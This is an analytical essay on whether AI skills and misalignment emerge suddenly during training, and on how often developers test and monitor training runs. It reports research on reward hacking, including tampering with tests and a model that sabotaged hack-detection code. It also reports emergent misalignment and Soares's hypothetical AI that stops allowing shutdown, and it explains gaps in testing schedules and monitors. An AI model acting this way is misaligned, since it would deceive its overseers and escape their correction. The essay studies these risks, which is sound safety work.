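Bundling may also explain why the loss in OpenAI's series began to fall faster in early 2026. Two days after OpenAI published the series, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to the data on behalf of METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, from a breakpoint in February 2026. They plotted one unreleased internal model but left it out of the fit.

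gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that mostly public information can explain this. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026, it solved the problem with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The company could then apply all of that research and use computing power that had built up in the meantime.

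The dates are plausible. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for a few overlapping runs of increasing size. The arithmetic is plausible too. If 24 months of delayed progress came out over six months, on top of six months of normal progress, loss would fall at five times the underlying rate without anyone working faster.

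The earlier part of the series also looks more like stops and starts than a steady decline. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, which would have taken more than three and a half years at METR's earlier rate of 0.022 a year. The slope of METR's fit therefore averages a large early drop with a long flat stretch. If gw is right that the 0.76 model shares its pretraining with GPT-6.2, and it dates from around September 2026, loss has fallen by an average of about 0.043 a year since GPT-4. That is about twice METR's earlier rate and just over a quarter of its later one.

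OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. The company attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's most recent models. The company has far better information than outsiders, but its explanation is still a judgement, and the company has not published a breakdown.

Future models should help to settle the question. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the company has used up the old research and spare computing power. Pachocki instead thinks that AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at METR's faster rate and about three years at the slower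 one.

METR plotted the models by release date, so the delays described above can also distort the slope. If OpenAI held back some early models longer than later ones, the later points would be closer together in time than the training runs behind them, and the decline would look steeper than it was.

### Different data and different tokens

Comparing two models by their loss on one fixed text can mislead if they learned from different kinds of text, so Patel and Han (2026) rejected this method in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data improved computing efficiency 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for better models and training methods.

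The experiments used far less computing power than commercial models do, so the exact ratio may not hold for OpenAI. But if much of the progress in pretraining comes from changing the data, that progress is hard to measure by loss, because changing the data makes losses hard to compare.

The problem is worse because OpenAI tests its models on code. A company that puts more code in its training data should get a lower loss on its own codebase, even if the model improves at nothing else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions adjusting the share of code as one of the unglamorous ways to improve pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that code is a poor test of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. The same objection could apply more weakly to its later models. Publishing the same series for ordinary prose would be a good check. If the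 loss fell only on code, that would suggest a change in the data mixture.

Losses are also hard to compare between models with different tokenizers. A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, and loss is an average per token. Mowshowitz raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it adopted after GPT-4, starting with GPT-4o. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens.

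As a made-up example, suppose a text contains 250 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model has a loss of 0.91 per token, for a total loss of 227.5. If the new tokens are 10% longer, the text contains only about 227 of them, so a model that predicts it equally well has a loss of 1.00 per token. The model appears to have gotten worse by slightly more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5.

An uncorrected tokenizer switch could therefore make the flat stretch after GPT-4 look flatter than it was, and exaggerate post-training's share of the progress in those years. It would not produce the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again. Loss per character would avoid the problem, because the number of characters does not depend on the tokenizer.

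Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of test data. The main risk is probably that a small sample of one company's code does not represent much else. Random error matters less because every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all.

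Even with perfect measurements, it would be hard to say how large the recent improvement is, because nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. That minimum is above zero because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. The table shows, for three guesses at the minimum, how much of the loss above it each step would have removed.

| Assumed minimum loss | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (0.99 to 0.91) | GPT-4 to the later model (0.91 to 0.76) |
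|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% |
| 0.50 | 16% | 37% |
| 0.65 | 24% | 58% |

If the minimum is 0.65, the later model eliminated more than half of GPT-4's avoidable errors. Its results in mathematics would then be less surprising than they seem from a drop of 0.15.

Other companies' figures do not yet resolve these doubts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve on 4 December, which also falls over time. But developers use different test texts and training data, so nobody can compare the two curves directly. Kaplan adds that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's series plotted against computing power instead of date, which would help show whether the recent fall came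 from larger runs or better methods.

### One point per model

Each point in OpenAI's series comes from a separate training run, so the series could be smooth no matter how many abilities the models acquired suddenly during those runs.

The series also covers only a small part of the drop in loss during each run. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 1 in 200,000, for a loss of ln 200,000, or about 12.2. A run that ends at 0.76 therefore reduces the loss by more than 11. The difference between GPT-3.5 and the 0.76 model is 0.23, about 2% of that drop.

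OpenAI could learn more from checkpoints of the 0.76 model's own training run. The model's loss presumably passed through values close to those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as it fell. If OpenAI kept checkpoints from the last part of the run, it could give several of them the same post-training and test them on the same open problems in mathematics. That would show whether the ability grew steadily as the loss fell or appeared between two neighbouring checkpoints.

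The changing slope of the series limits what can be concluded from the calculation for GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Steady growth would be enough to produce steps of roughly the observed size, but a long pause followed by a burst can produce the same endpoints, so the calculation does not show that growth was steady. OpenAI's base models seem to have improved in this uneven way, while its post-training improved on a different schedule. Evidence of gradual development has to come from dated measurements made between the releases.

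METR's redacted chart of Anthropic's models offers a little evidence of this kind. dprkay noticed that two unreleased models had the same dates as public ones, and inferred that each pair were different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. The gaps within the pairs were 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year on its own index. If the inference is right, each model changed only modestly between checkpoints, but two pairs are too few to show how smoothly Anthropic's models develop in general.

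## Why neither kind of suddenness implies the other

A released model is the end point of a training run, so a series of releases shows only end points. If two runs produced equally capable models, one through steady improvement and the other after gaining half of its capability in a single afternoon, outsiders could not tell from the released models which was which. A complete record of either run would also not show how the finished model compares with the company's previous release, or how long customers had waited for it.

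All four combinations of sudden and gradual can therefore occur. The leading companies don't publish learning curves for their commercial runs, so most of the cases in this table are at least partly hypothetical.

| | Releases stay on trend | A release beats the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual learning in the run | Du and colleagues' models got better at MMLU gradually once their loss was low enough. If a company released such checkpoints every few weeks, the public would see a gentle slope. | Imaginary: one run improves steadily for three years, faster than the company's earlier models did, and the public sees only the result. |
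| Sudden learning in the run | Induction heads formed within about 1% of training in models that Olsson and colleagues tracked. If every new model forms them early in its own run, no release adds them. | Sun and colleagues' model went from solving under 1% of its robot puzzles to solving nearly all of them. Anyone who had only the starting model and the finished one would see a jump. |

### Two thought experiments

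Suppose a company's releases have been improving by 10 points a year on some capability index. It then releases nothing for three years, while a single training run adds 15 points a year at a constant rate. When the model comes out, it scores 45 points higher than the last release. That is 15 points more than the earlier trend would have given, so the release is a jump equal to 18 extra months of progress at the old rate. Yet the model improved steadily throughout training, gaining only 0.45 points in each 1% of the run, or about 11 days.

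The jump requires both the faster rate of improvement and the long gap between releases. If the score had risen by 10 points a year, the increase between releases would have matched the trend exactly. If the developer had published a checkpoint every month, the public would have seen a steeper trend made up of 36 gains of 1.25 points each, rather than a jump.

Suppose that in a 100-day run, a model goes from 0% to 100% on some skill in 12 hours, and the developer publishes a checkpoint every week. The chance that a checkpoint falls within those 12 hours is 1 in 14. Otherwise, the skill is absent in one checkpoint and complete in the next. The learning is still sudden despite the frequent releases, but people who test for the skill can find out about it within a week.

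Whether a skill learned suddenly between two released checkpoints counts as a release jump depends on the test. On a test of that skill alone, the earlier trend was flat, so no number of years at that rate would have produced the gain. On an index that averages a thousand skills equally, the same gain adds a tenth of a percentage point. The Pythia models come close to this case, since Baherwani and colleagues found narrow skills emerging abruptly in them, and anyone can download the checkpoints from before and after the change.

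Sudden learning may leave no public trace in ordinary releases. Each newly pretrained model starts from random parameters and has to learn everything again, so a skill that every finished model has may have been learned abruptly in each training run. Users never see a model from before the change. Sudden learning can also go unnoticed if nobody outside the company tests for the skill, if the developer has trained the model to refuse requests that would reveal it, or if the public measure averages it with many other skills.

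### A thousand skills

Averaging can hide abrupt learning almost completely. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills during a run, each of them instantly, at independent random times spread evenly over the run. Its score is the share of the skills it has. The expected number of new skills in each 1% of the run is

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Most of these periods therefore bring between 7 and 13 skills and raise the score by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points. Halfway through the run, the model has 500 skills, give or take about 16. A graph of the whole run looks nearly straight, although no skill took any time to learn.

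Now suppose that 300 of the skills depend on one shared component, which the model learns halfway through the run. By then it has learned half of the other 700 skills, so gaining these 300 raises its score from 35% to 65%. In the 1% of the run when this happens, the model learns about 307 skills, compared with 7 in a typical 1%.

The 30-point step assumes that the component was the only thing missing. Suppose instead that each of the 300 skills also needs a part of its own, which the model learns at a random time. If the component arrives after a fraction c of the run, then

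skills that switch on at once ≈ 300 × c

because that many already have their other part. A component that arrives a tenth of the way through the run adds 3 points to the score, and one that arrives nine-tenths of the way through adds 27. The longer a bottleneck lasts, the bigger the step when it goes.

In every version, the finished model has all 1,000 skills. The company could release it without anyone outside knowing whether the run contained a step.

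### The quantization model

The first version of this sum resembles a well-known explanation of why loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge consists of discrete units, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a procedure, such as continuing a numbered sequence, and a model either has it or lacks it. They assumed that networks learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that usefulness follows a power law, with the k-th quantum helping on a share of predictions

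p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If each quantum reduces the loss by the same amount wherever it helps, a model that has learned the first n of them has an average loss L_n for which

L_n − L_∞ ∝ n^−α

where L_∞ is the loss of a model that has learned them all. This is the smooth curve that developers see. The jumps are still there, but they are tiny. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083, on the assumption that the number of quanta grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Halving the avoidable loss would then take 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta. For a model that already has 1,000 quanta, one more lowers the avoidable loss by less than one part in ten thousand.

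They tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 parity tasks, some much more common than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly. The networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. This shows that the mechanism works at least on data designed to suit it.

The pattern is less clear in ordinary text. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular size, but more typically it improved at several sizes, as if the model needed several quanta to predict the token. They called the first kind of token "monogenic" and the second "polygenic", by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. Even the sharp drops could be noise, since the researchers had only one run at each size.

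They described discreteness as probably their riskiest assumption, because it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth at every level than to suppose that most tokens depend on many hidden jumps. They also treated the quanta as independent, but acknowledged that some might depend on others, as in the 300-skill example. In their model, performance on a task improves abruptly if the task needs only one quantum or several that the network learns close together, and gradually if the network learns them far apart.

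The quantization model may be wrong about when skills are learned even if skills are discrete. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model often predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper keeps the discrete skills but changes the assumption that the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it comes up.

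### Breakthroughs under smooth loss curves

If most tokens depend on several skills, even the loss on a single token can average away a sudden change. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate the skills by splitting each change in the model's parameters into directions. Suppose the parameters move from θ_t to θ_(t+1) between two checkpoints. The part of the change in the loss on example x that comes from movement along direction b is approximately

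(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance from θ_t to θ_(t+1) along b)

plus a correction for curvature. They then grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways along the same direction, since such examples probably rely on the same skill.

The first test used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the answer digits by ordinary loss separated them by position but not by whether the model had to carry a 1. At most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. With the new method, one group reached 97%, so the method had recovered carrying as a separate skill without anyone specifying that skill in advance.

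The overall loss levelled off at around step 1,000. Of the groups found with the new method, 35.5% had a breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But Kangaslahti and colleagues located each breakthrough at the sharpest bend in a curve, as Chen and colleagues did for BERT. The 35.5% therefore includes every group whose sharpest bend came late, even if that bend was gentle.

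Similar groups appeared in a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. One consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Some changes lowered the loss on one group but raised it on another. Along one direction, when the loss fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them, it rose on similar-looking phrases such as list items, and vice versa.

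These hidden breakthroughs are not necessarily sudden acquisitions, because the contribution from one direction can change abruptly while the total loss on a group of examples falls smoothly. In that case, the model's ability improves smoothly too. The method has only worked on small models so far, and it needs very frequent checkpoints. In the addition experiment, the researchers measured the loss every 20 steps.

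A simpler method works at a much larger scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss on individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of training text. They fitted an S-shaped drop to each token:

loss(t) ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))]

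Here τ is the time of the drop, λ is how abrupt it is and Δ is its size. When the drops were lined up by τ, the curves had much the same shape. Replacing every token's drop with the average shape, and keeping only the times, still reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve. The drops became less frequent as training went on, roughly following a power law. So the smooth overall curve comes mainly from when the model learns each token, in line with the quantization model.

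Each curve is fitted to one main drop, so it cannot show how many smaller improvements a token had. A good fit also doesn't prove that the drop was sudden, because an S-curve can be shallow. Some of the evidence comes from comparing finished models of different sizes, where a drop is a jump between scales rather than a change within one model.

Sudden learning can still be predictable. In examples from three runs with different seeds, Wang and colleagues found that the loss on the same token dropped at similar times. When they used the learning times from one run to choose training text with many tokens the model was due to learn next, the validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) fell 11% faster. By contrast, copying in the Pythia models emerged at very different steps depending on the seed. Perhaps the data mostly determine when a model learns ordinary tokens, while finding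 a rare attention pattern depends more on luck. The two studies used different models and tests, so they don't settle this.

Sparse checkpoints can cause the opposite mistake, merging several small breakthroughs into one large one. In the normal BERT run that Chen and colleagues examined, predictions based on short and long stretches of context seemed to improve at the same time. In the run that penalised grammatical attention heads, they improved one after another, starting with the longest contexts. The normal run's improvement came later in training, when the checkpoints were further apart, and this may be the only reason it looked simultaneous. Likewise, 300 skills that appear to improve together could have improved at different times between two checkpoints.

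### The argument from a compact core

The sharp left turn resembles the 300-skill example, with general reasoning as the shared component. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share a simple logical structure, just as countless facts about adding up apples share the rules of arithmetic. He compares this structure to a well that a learning system eventually slides into, but says "there's no analogous alignment well to slide into", meaning that nothing comparable pulls the system toward its developers' goals.

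His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection shaped apes to leave descendants, but when humans became able to reason about almost anything, they did not adopt that aim, and instead built rockets and invented condoms. The AI he describes need not be able to redesign itself, since humans surpassed other animals without that ability.

As an argument about suddenness, the reasoning has five steps:

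1. General reasoning is a compact algorithm.
2. Partial versions of it help little.
3. So a model acquires it in a short window of training.
4. That window is shorter than the observation interval.
5. So capability outruns alignment before anyone notices.

The first three claims are about the training run, and the fourth is about observers. The conclusion mixes the two, because it concerns both whether the model's alignment fails and whether anyone notices. Soares himself commits to less than this, since he expects capabilities to improve quickly but does not say how many training steps or days it would take.

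**Is general reasoning compact?** Quintin Pope objects that humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could pass on ideas at a much higher rate. Language models already absorb human ideas in bulk, so on this view they have no comparable leap left to make. Byrnes (2025) replies in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that passing on ideas is only one of three ingredients, along with selecting the good ones and building on them without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. He judged in January 2025 that public AI models could not do this to any significant degree. Strong results in mathematics since then do not refute him, because he was most interested in fields where no computer can check the answer.

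The quantization model suggests another objection, that general ability might be a long list of small skills with no core. Even if a core exists and helps with nearly every prediction, a model should learn it early, before it has learned enough to be dangerous. But useful abilities are not always easy to learn. When Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers on 32-bit inputs, the models could not learn parities that depended on a moderate number of those bits, even though the training data contained nothing else.

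In a parity task, knowing only two of the three relevant bits doesn't help. Reasoning seems different, since a person can use a mostly correct argument from a model and fix the rest. The finding that most tokens improve at several model sizes also suggests partial progress. Byrnes accepts that an AI with some of his three ingredients can contribute when people supply the others, but he expects an AI with all three to be far more useful because it could keep making discoveries on its own. Partial versions could therefore help a good deal and still leave a large jump in usefulness when the last ingredient is added.

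A model can take a long time to assemble a compact algorithm. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learned internal features before suddenly mastering a whole task. Their performance showed little sign of this gradual learning, but someone who knew which features to look for might have seen the change coming.

Byrnes expects the transition to come from a better learning algorithm or training method. Someone might start a new run with it and watch the model's ability keep climbing, but he would bet on something "more gradual than literally a single run", perhaps taking a couple of years. The change would then be spread over several models, and no single run would need to contain a sudden jump.

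Vika (Victoria Krakovna), Varma and colleagues (2022) also treat suddenness as optional in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*. Their three main claims are that capabilities will generalise to many domains, that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during this transition, and that people will be unable to intervene. They list two further claims that would increase the risk but are not essential: that capabilities generalise in all domains at once, and that they do so in a discrete leap.

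Their explanation of how a leap could happen matches the arithmetic of a late bottleneck. Many abilities improve continuously, but one missing skill limits how much the AI can do with them. That skill might be situational awareness, the AI's understanding of its place in the world and how its training works. They also describe changes that need no further training. For example, an AI with a memory could accumulate knowledge until it passed a critical point, while its parameters stayed the same. Neither a graph of training steps nor a graph of releases would show this.

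Whether a change is shorter than the interval between observations depends on who is observing. A change that takes up 1% of a 100-day run lasts one day. A developer who tested checkpoints every few hours would see it in progress, but the public would see only the next release. So someone can accept all of the argument's claims about the run and still reject its conclusion. A change that takes months can also go unnoticed if nobody runs the right test.

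Soares doubts that the usual tests would help. He imagines a company that trains its AI systems to let operators remove them from video games and to answer moral questions correctly. The scores keep improving, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then the system becomes capable enough to see that shutdown would interfere with its goals, and it stops behaving as it was trained to. In his view, testing more often would not have revealed the problem.

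Some critics argue that alignment generalises further than capability. As Byrnes summarises their case, people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. For example, he has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI that learned human preferences could likewise have good preferences about things it can't yet do.

Byrnes doubts that those preferences would survive once an AI began inventing new ideas and options for itself. He imagines a designer called Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago to leave as many descendants as possible. She gave them a taste for sugar and an interest in sex, and tested the design in the Africa of the time, where it worked well. If she came back today, she would find ice cream, video games and birth control. Byrnes grants that developers can supervise an AI far more closely than Ev supervised humans, but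 he is not convinced they could keep up with one that was making discoveries on its own.

Alignment could also fall behind without a sudden change. Vika and colleagues allow that people might notice the transition but be unable to make enough progress on alignment in time. More frequent testing would warn them earlier, but they would still need an alignment method that worked on the new system.

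## Catching misalignment while a model is being trained

More frequent testing gives earlier warning, but a warning is useful only if the developer has time to act on it. Suppose a misaligned model shows a first detectable sign at one moment and commits its first harmful act at a later one. In the worst case, the sign appears just after a test and nobody sees it until the next. The developer is therefore certain to be in time only if

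lead time > observation interval + response time

Lead time is the period between the sign and the harmful act. Response time includes running the test, interpreting the result, deciding what to do and stopping the model. If the sign is equally likely to appear at any moment between two tests, the chance of acting in time is

chance = (lead time − response time) / observation interval

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1.

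Take a training run of 90 days. The transitions in the Pythia models took less than 0.7% of a run, which here would be

90 × 0.007 = 0.63 days, or about 15 hours

Suppose a dangerous behaviour develops over those 15 hours, with a detectable sign at the start and a harmful act at the end. If the developer needs three hours to respond, it would have to test at least every 12 hours to be sure of catching the behaviour in time. Daily tests would have a 50% chance of catching it in time, and weekly tests a 7% chance.

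Lead time can be much longer or shorter than the transition. A model might become deceptive within 15 hours but be unable to do damage until it gets access to real tools several weeks later. A tendency that built up slowly might leave no lead time if the first detectable sign was the harmful act itself. No testing schedule can catch that in time, so the developer has to limit what the model can access.

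### Tests triggered by computing power

The first company frameworks tied their minimum testing schedules largely to computing power. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for tests of dangerous capabilities each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests at each doubling of effective compute.

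If every training step uses the same amount of computing power, the compute rules put most of their tests near the start of a run. On the doubling schedule, a developer who tests on day 45 of a 90-day run has no other test due until the run ends, so the last half goes unexamined. On the fourfold schedule, the last test before the end could come 22.5 days in, which leaves the last three-quarters unexamined. Anthropic's three-month rule would add only about one test to a run of this length.

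The table compares the two compute schedules, each used alone, with testing at fixed intervals. It assumes a lead time of five days, a response time of one day, and a sign that appears at a random moment in the longest gap between tests.

| Testing schedule | Longest gap in a 90-day run | Chance of acting in time |
|---|---|---|
| Each fourfold increase in compute | 67.5 days | 6% |
| Each doubling of compute | 45 days | 9% |
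| Weekly | 7 days | 57% |
| Every four days | 4 days | 100% |

A doubling is also a long interval compared with some measured transitions. The improvement in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues studied took roughly one doubling of the training text, so even on the stricter schedule, a similar change could begin just after one test and finish just before the next.

Anthropic partly compensated with a safety buffer, setting its tests to trigger slightly below the capability levels that worried it. A buffer works if the model can't cross it between two tests, so it has to be larger than the biggest gain the model might make in that time. That gain is hard to estimate when models can acquire capabilities suddenly.

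Computing power is a poor guide to when misalignment might appear, because developers shape much of a model's behaviour in post-training. If post-training uses the last 10% of a model's total computing power, a schedule that tests the model at 50% and 100% of that total includes no tests during post-training. A rule that triggered tests by comparing a model's raw computing power with its predecessor's might never trigger one for a model like GPT-5, which probably used less than its predecessor.

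### What developers require now

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes real incidents that unreleased models caused during testing and training in 2026, as well as failures that employees saw while using one long-running model and that existing evaluations had not captured. According to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

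METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that, under earlier frameworks, companies typically planned to evaluate models during training as well as before and after deployment. But many of the binding requirements applied at deployment. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needed adequate safeguards before deployment, and only a model at the higher "Critical" level also needed them during development. The frontier governance framework that OpenAI wrote for Californian and European law covers models it has deployed externally and, in some cases, internally.

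In August 2026, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also expanded its live monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

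This brings the observation interval close to zero and the response time to about an hour, which would leave plenty of time to respond to a problem that developed over 15 hours. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models. The monitors still have to recognise the behaviour, and a capable agent can do a lot in an hour. Noticing the problem and deciding what to do take up most of that hour. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

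OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to reach for AI.

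Some of the guidelines would shorten the response time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a live monitor tuned to miss as little as possible, with alerts that can pause a run automatically. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the run stops if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Several senior managers could each veto a run. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, such as in training data or in grading other models, because stopping the run would not undo the effects of that use.

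The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi called them a good list but wanted the definition of an incident to include any harmful intention or attempt, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. That would lengthen the lead time, because a model can attempt harm well before it succeeds.

OpenAI has since added a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company relies more heavily on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of the model's alignment. It also evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that doesn't.

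Anthropic's policy has moved away from a schedule based on computing power. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3.0 relies heavily on Risk Reports published every three to six months. A 90-day training run could begin and end between two reports, so they cannot replace checks during training.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects to relying on safety cases to decide when to stop. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than expected even if the driver can see the edge clearly. He mainly criticizes using safety cases to block deployment, but the same argument applies to response time during training. Stopping a model may take seconds, but making it safe to continue takes much longer. After one of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI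 halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, which would be 12% of a 90-day schedule.

Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies under pressure to continue would tend to accept weak arguments.

### How suddenly misaligned behaviour starts

Much of the evidence on when misalignment begins comes from models deliberately trained on flawed data. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, begins to behave harmfully in unrelated conversations.

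Two studies from 2025 described this change as a phase transition. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters, in some cases by training only a very small added component. They found that an abrupt change inside that component corresponded to an abrupt change in behaviour. Arnold and Lörch tracked models' answers during fine-tuning and found that the behaviour changed after the peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the parameters. If that order were reliable, the peak could serve as a warning.

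*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on this. Its experiments produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning, but gradient norms and changes in the added components did not consistently predict when it would begin. These signals rose and fell whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The behaviour was also sensitive to superficial features of the training data. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. After the researchers evened out the superficial differences between the datasets, they could repeatedly move models between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

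*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) suggests that developers who keep checkpoints can often avoid misalignment by stopping training early. The experiment fine-tuned models from four families to write insecure code, saved a checkpoint every 5 steps of a 40-step run, and tested each checkpoint for the coding skill and misalignment. On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, a developer could have avoided misalignment completely by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill.

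So stopping early sacrificed little in most of these runs, though knowing when to stop still required testing for misalignment. We can't tell from these results how sudden the onset was, because the tests were five steps apart in a 40-step run. That is equivalent to testing about every 11 days in a 90-day run.

A model that shows no misalignment early in a training run can still become misaligned later. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suppressed emergent misalignment by constraining some of a model's internal features during fine-tuning. This worked well for one pass through the training data, but misalignment eventually came back when training continued, even with the constraints in place.

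Reward hacking is closer to what developers face in practice. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by tampering with the tests that check its code. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. When the model learned to hack, its scores on tests of other misaligned behaviour also rose sharply. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacks, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

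The start of hacking could therefore be a useful sign of broader misalignment, but if the two begin together, it gives no advance warning. The researchers had also made hacking more likely by describing the hacks in advance, so the timing could differ in an ordinary training run.

Pinning down that start requires a definition. For *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers gave an automatic judge a known bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and compared its scores with those of an unbiased judge. At training step t, the gap is

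G(t) = average of (biased score − unbiased score) over the answers sampled at that step

The researchers date the start of hacking to the first step where this gap and the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut both pass their thresholds. They chose 12 pairs of thresholds in advance so that the date would not depend on one arbitrary choice. Models tended to exploit biases about tone and wording early in the run and the preference for self-praise later. Like the point of emergence for a skill, the onset date does not show how quickly the behaviour spread.

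If developers could predict when hacking will begin, they could concentrate their tests around that date. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict it before the run starts, using data from 33 training recipes and more than 19 million model outputs. The median error was 11.3%, so if hacking began on day 40, half of the predictions would be off by more than about four and a half days. A developer could reasonably test every few hours from day 30 to day 50 and less often outside that window, but would still miss an onset that the simulator predicted badly.

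When hacking began depended on the training recipe and chance as well as the model's initial tendency to hack, so that tendency alone was not enough to predict the onset. Ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse, and having the model make more attempts at each problem made it start earlier. The researchers nearly doubled the time before hacking began by reordering the problems and identifying risky ones, and performance on the intended task also improved.

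### Smoother measures as early warnings

The alignment researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda have argued that testers can often predict behaviour that appears abruptly by tracking a smoother measure. A tester can write a dangerous answer and calculate the probability that the model would give it, rather than waiting for the model to produce one. The logarithm of that probability may rise steadily while the answer is still far too rare to appear in ordinary tests.

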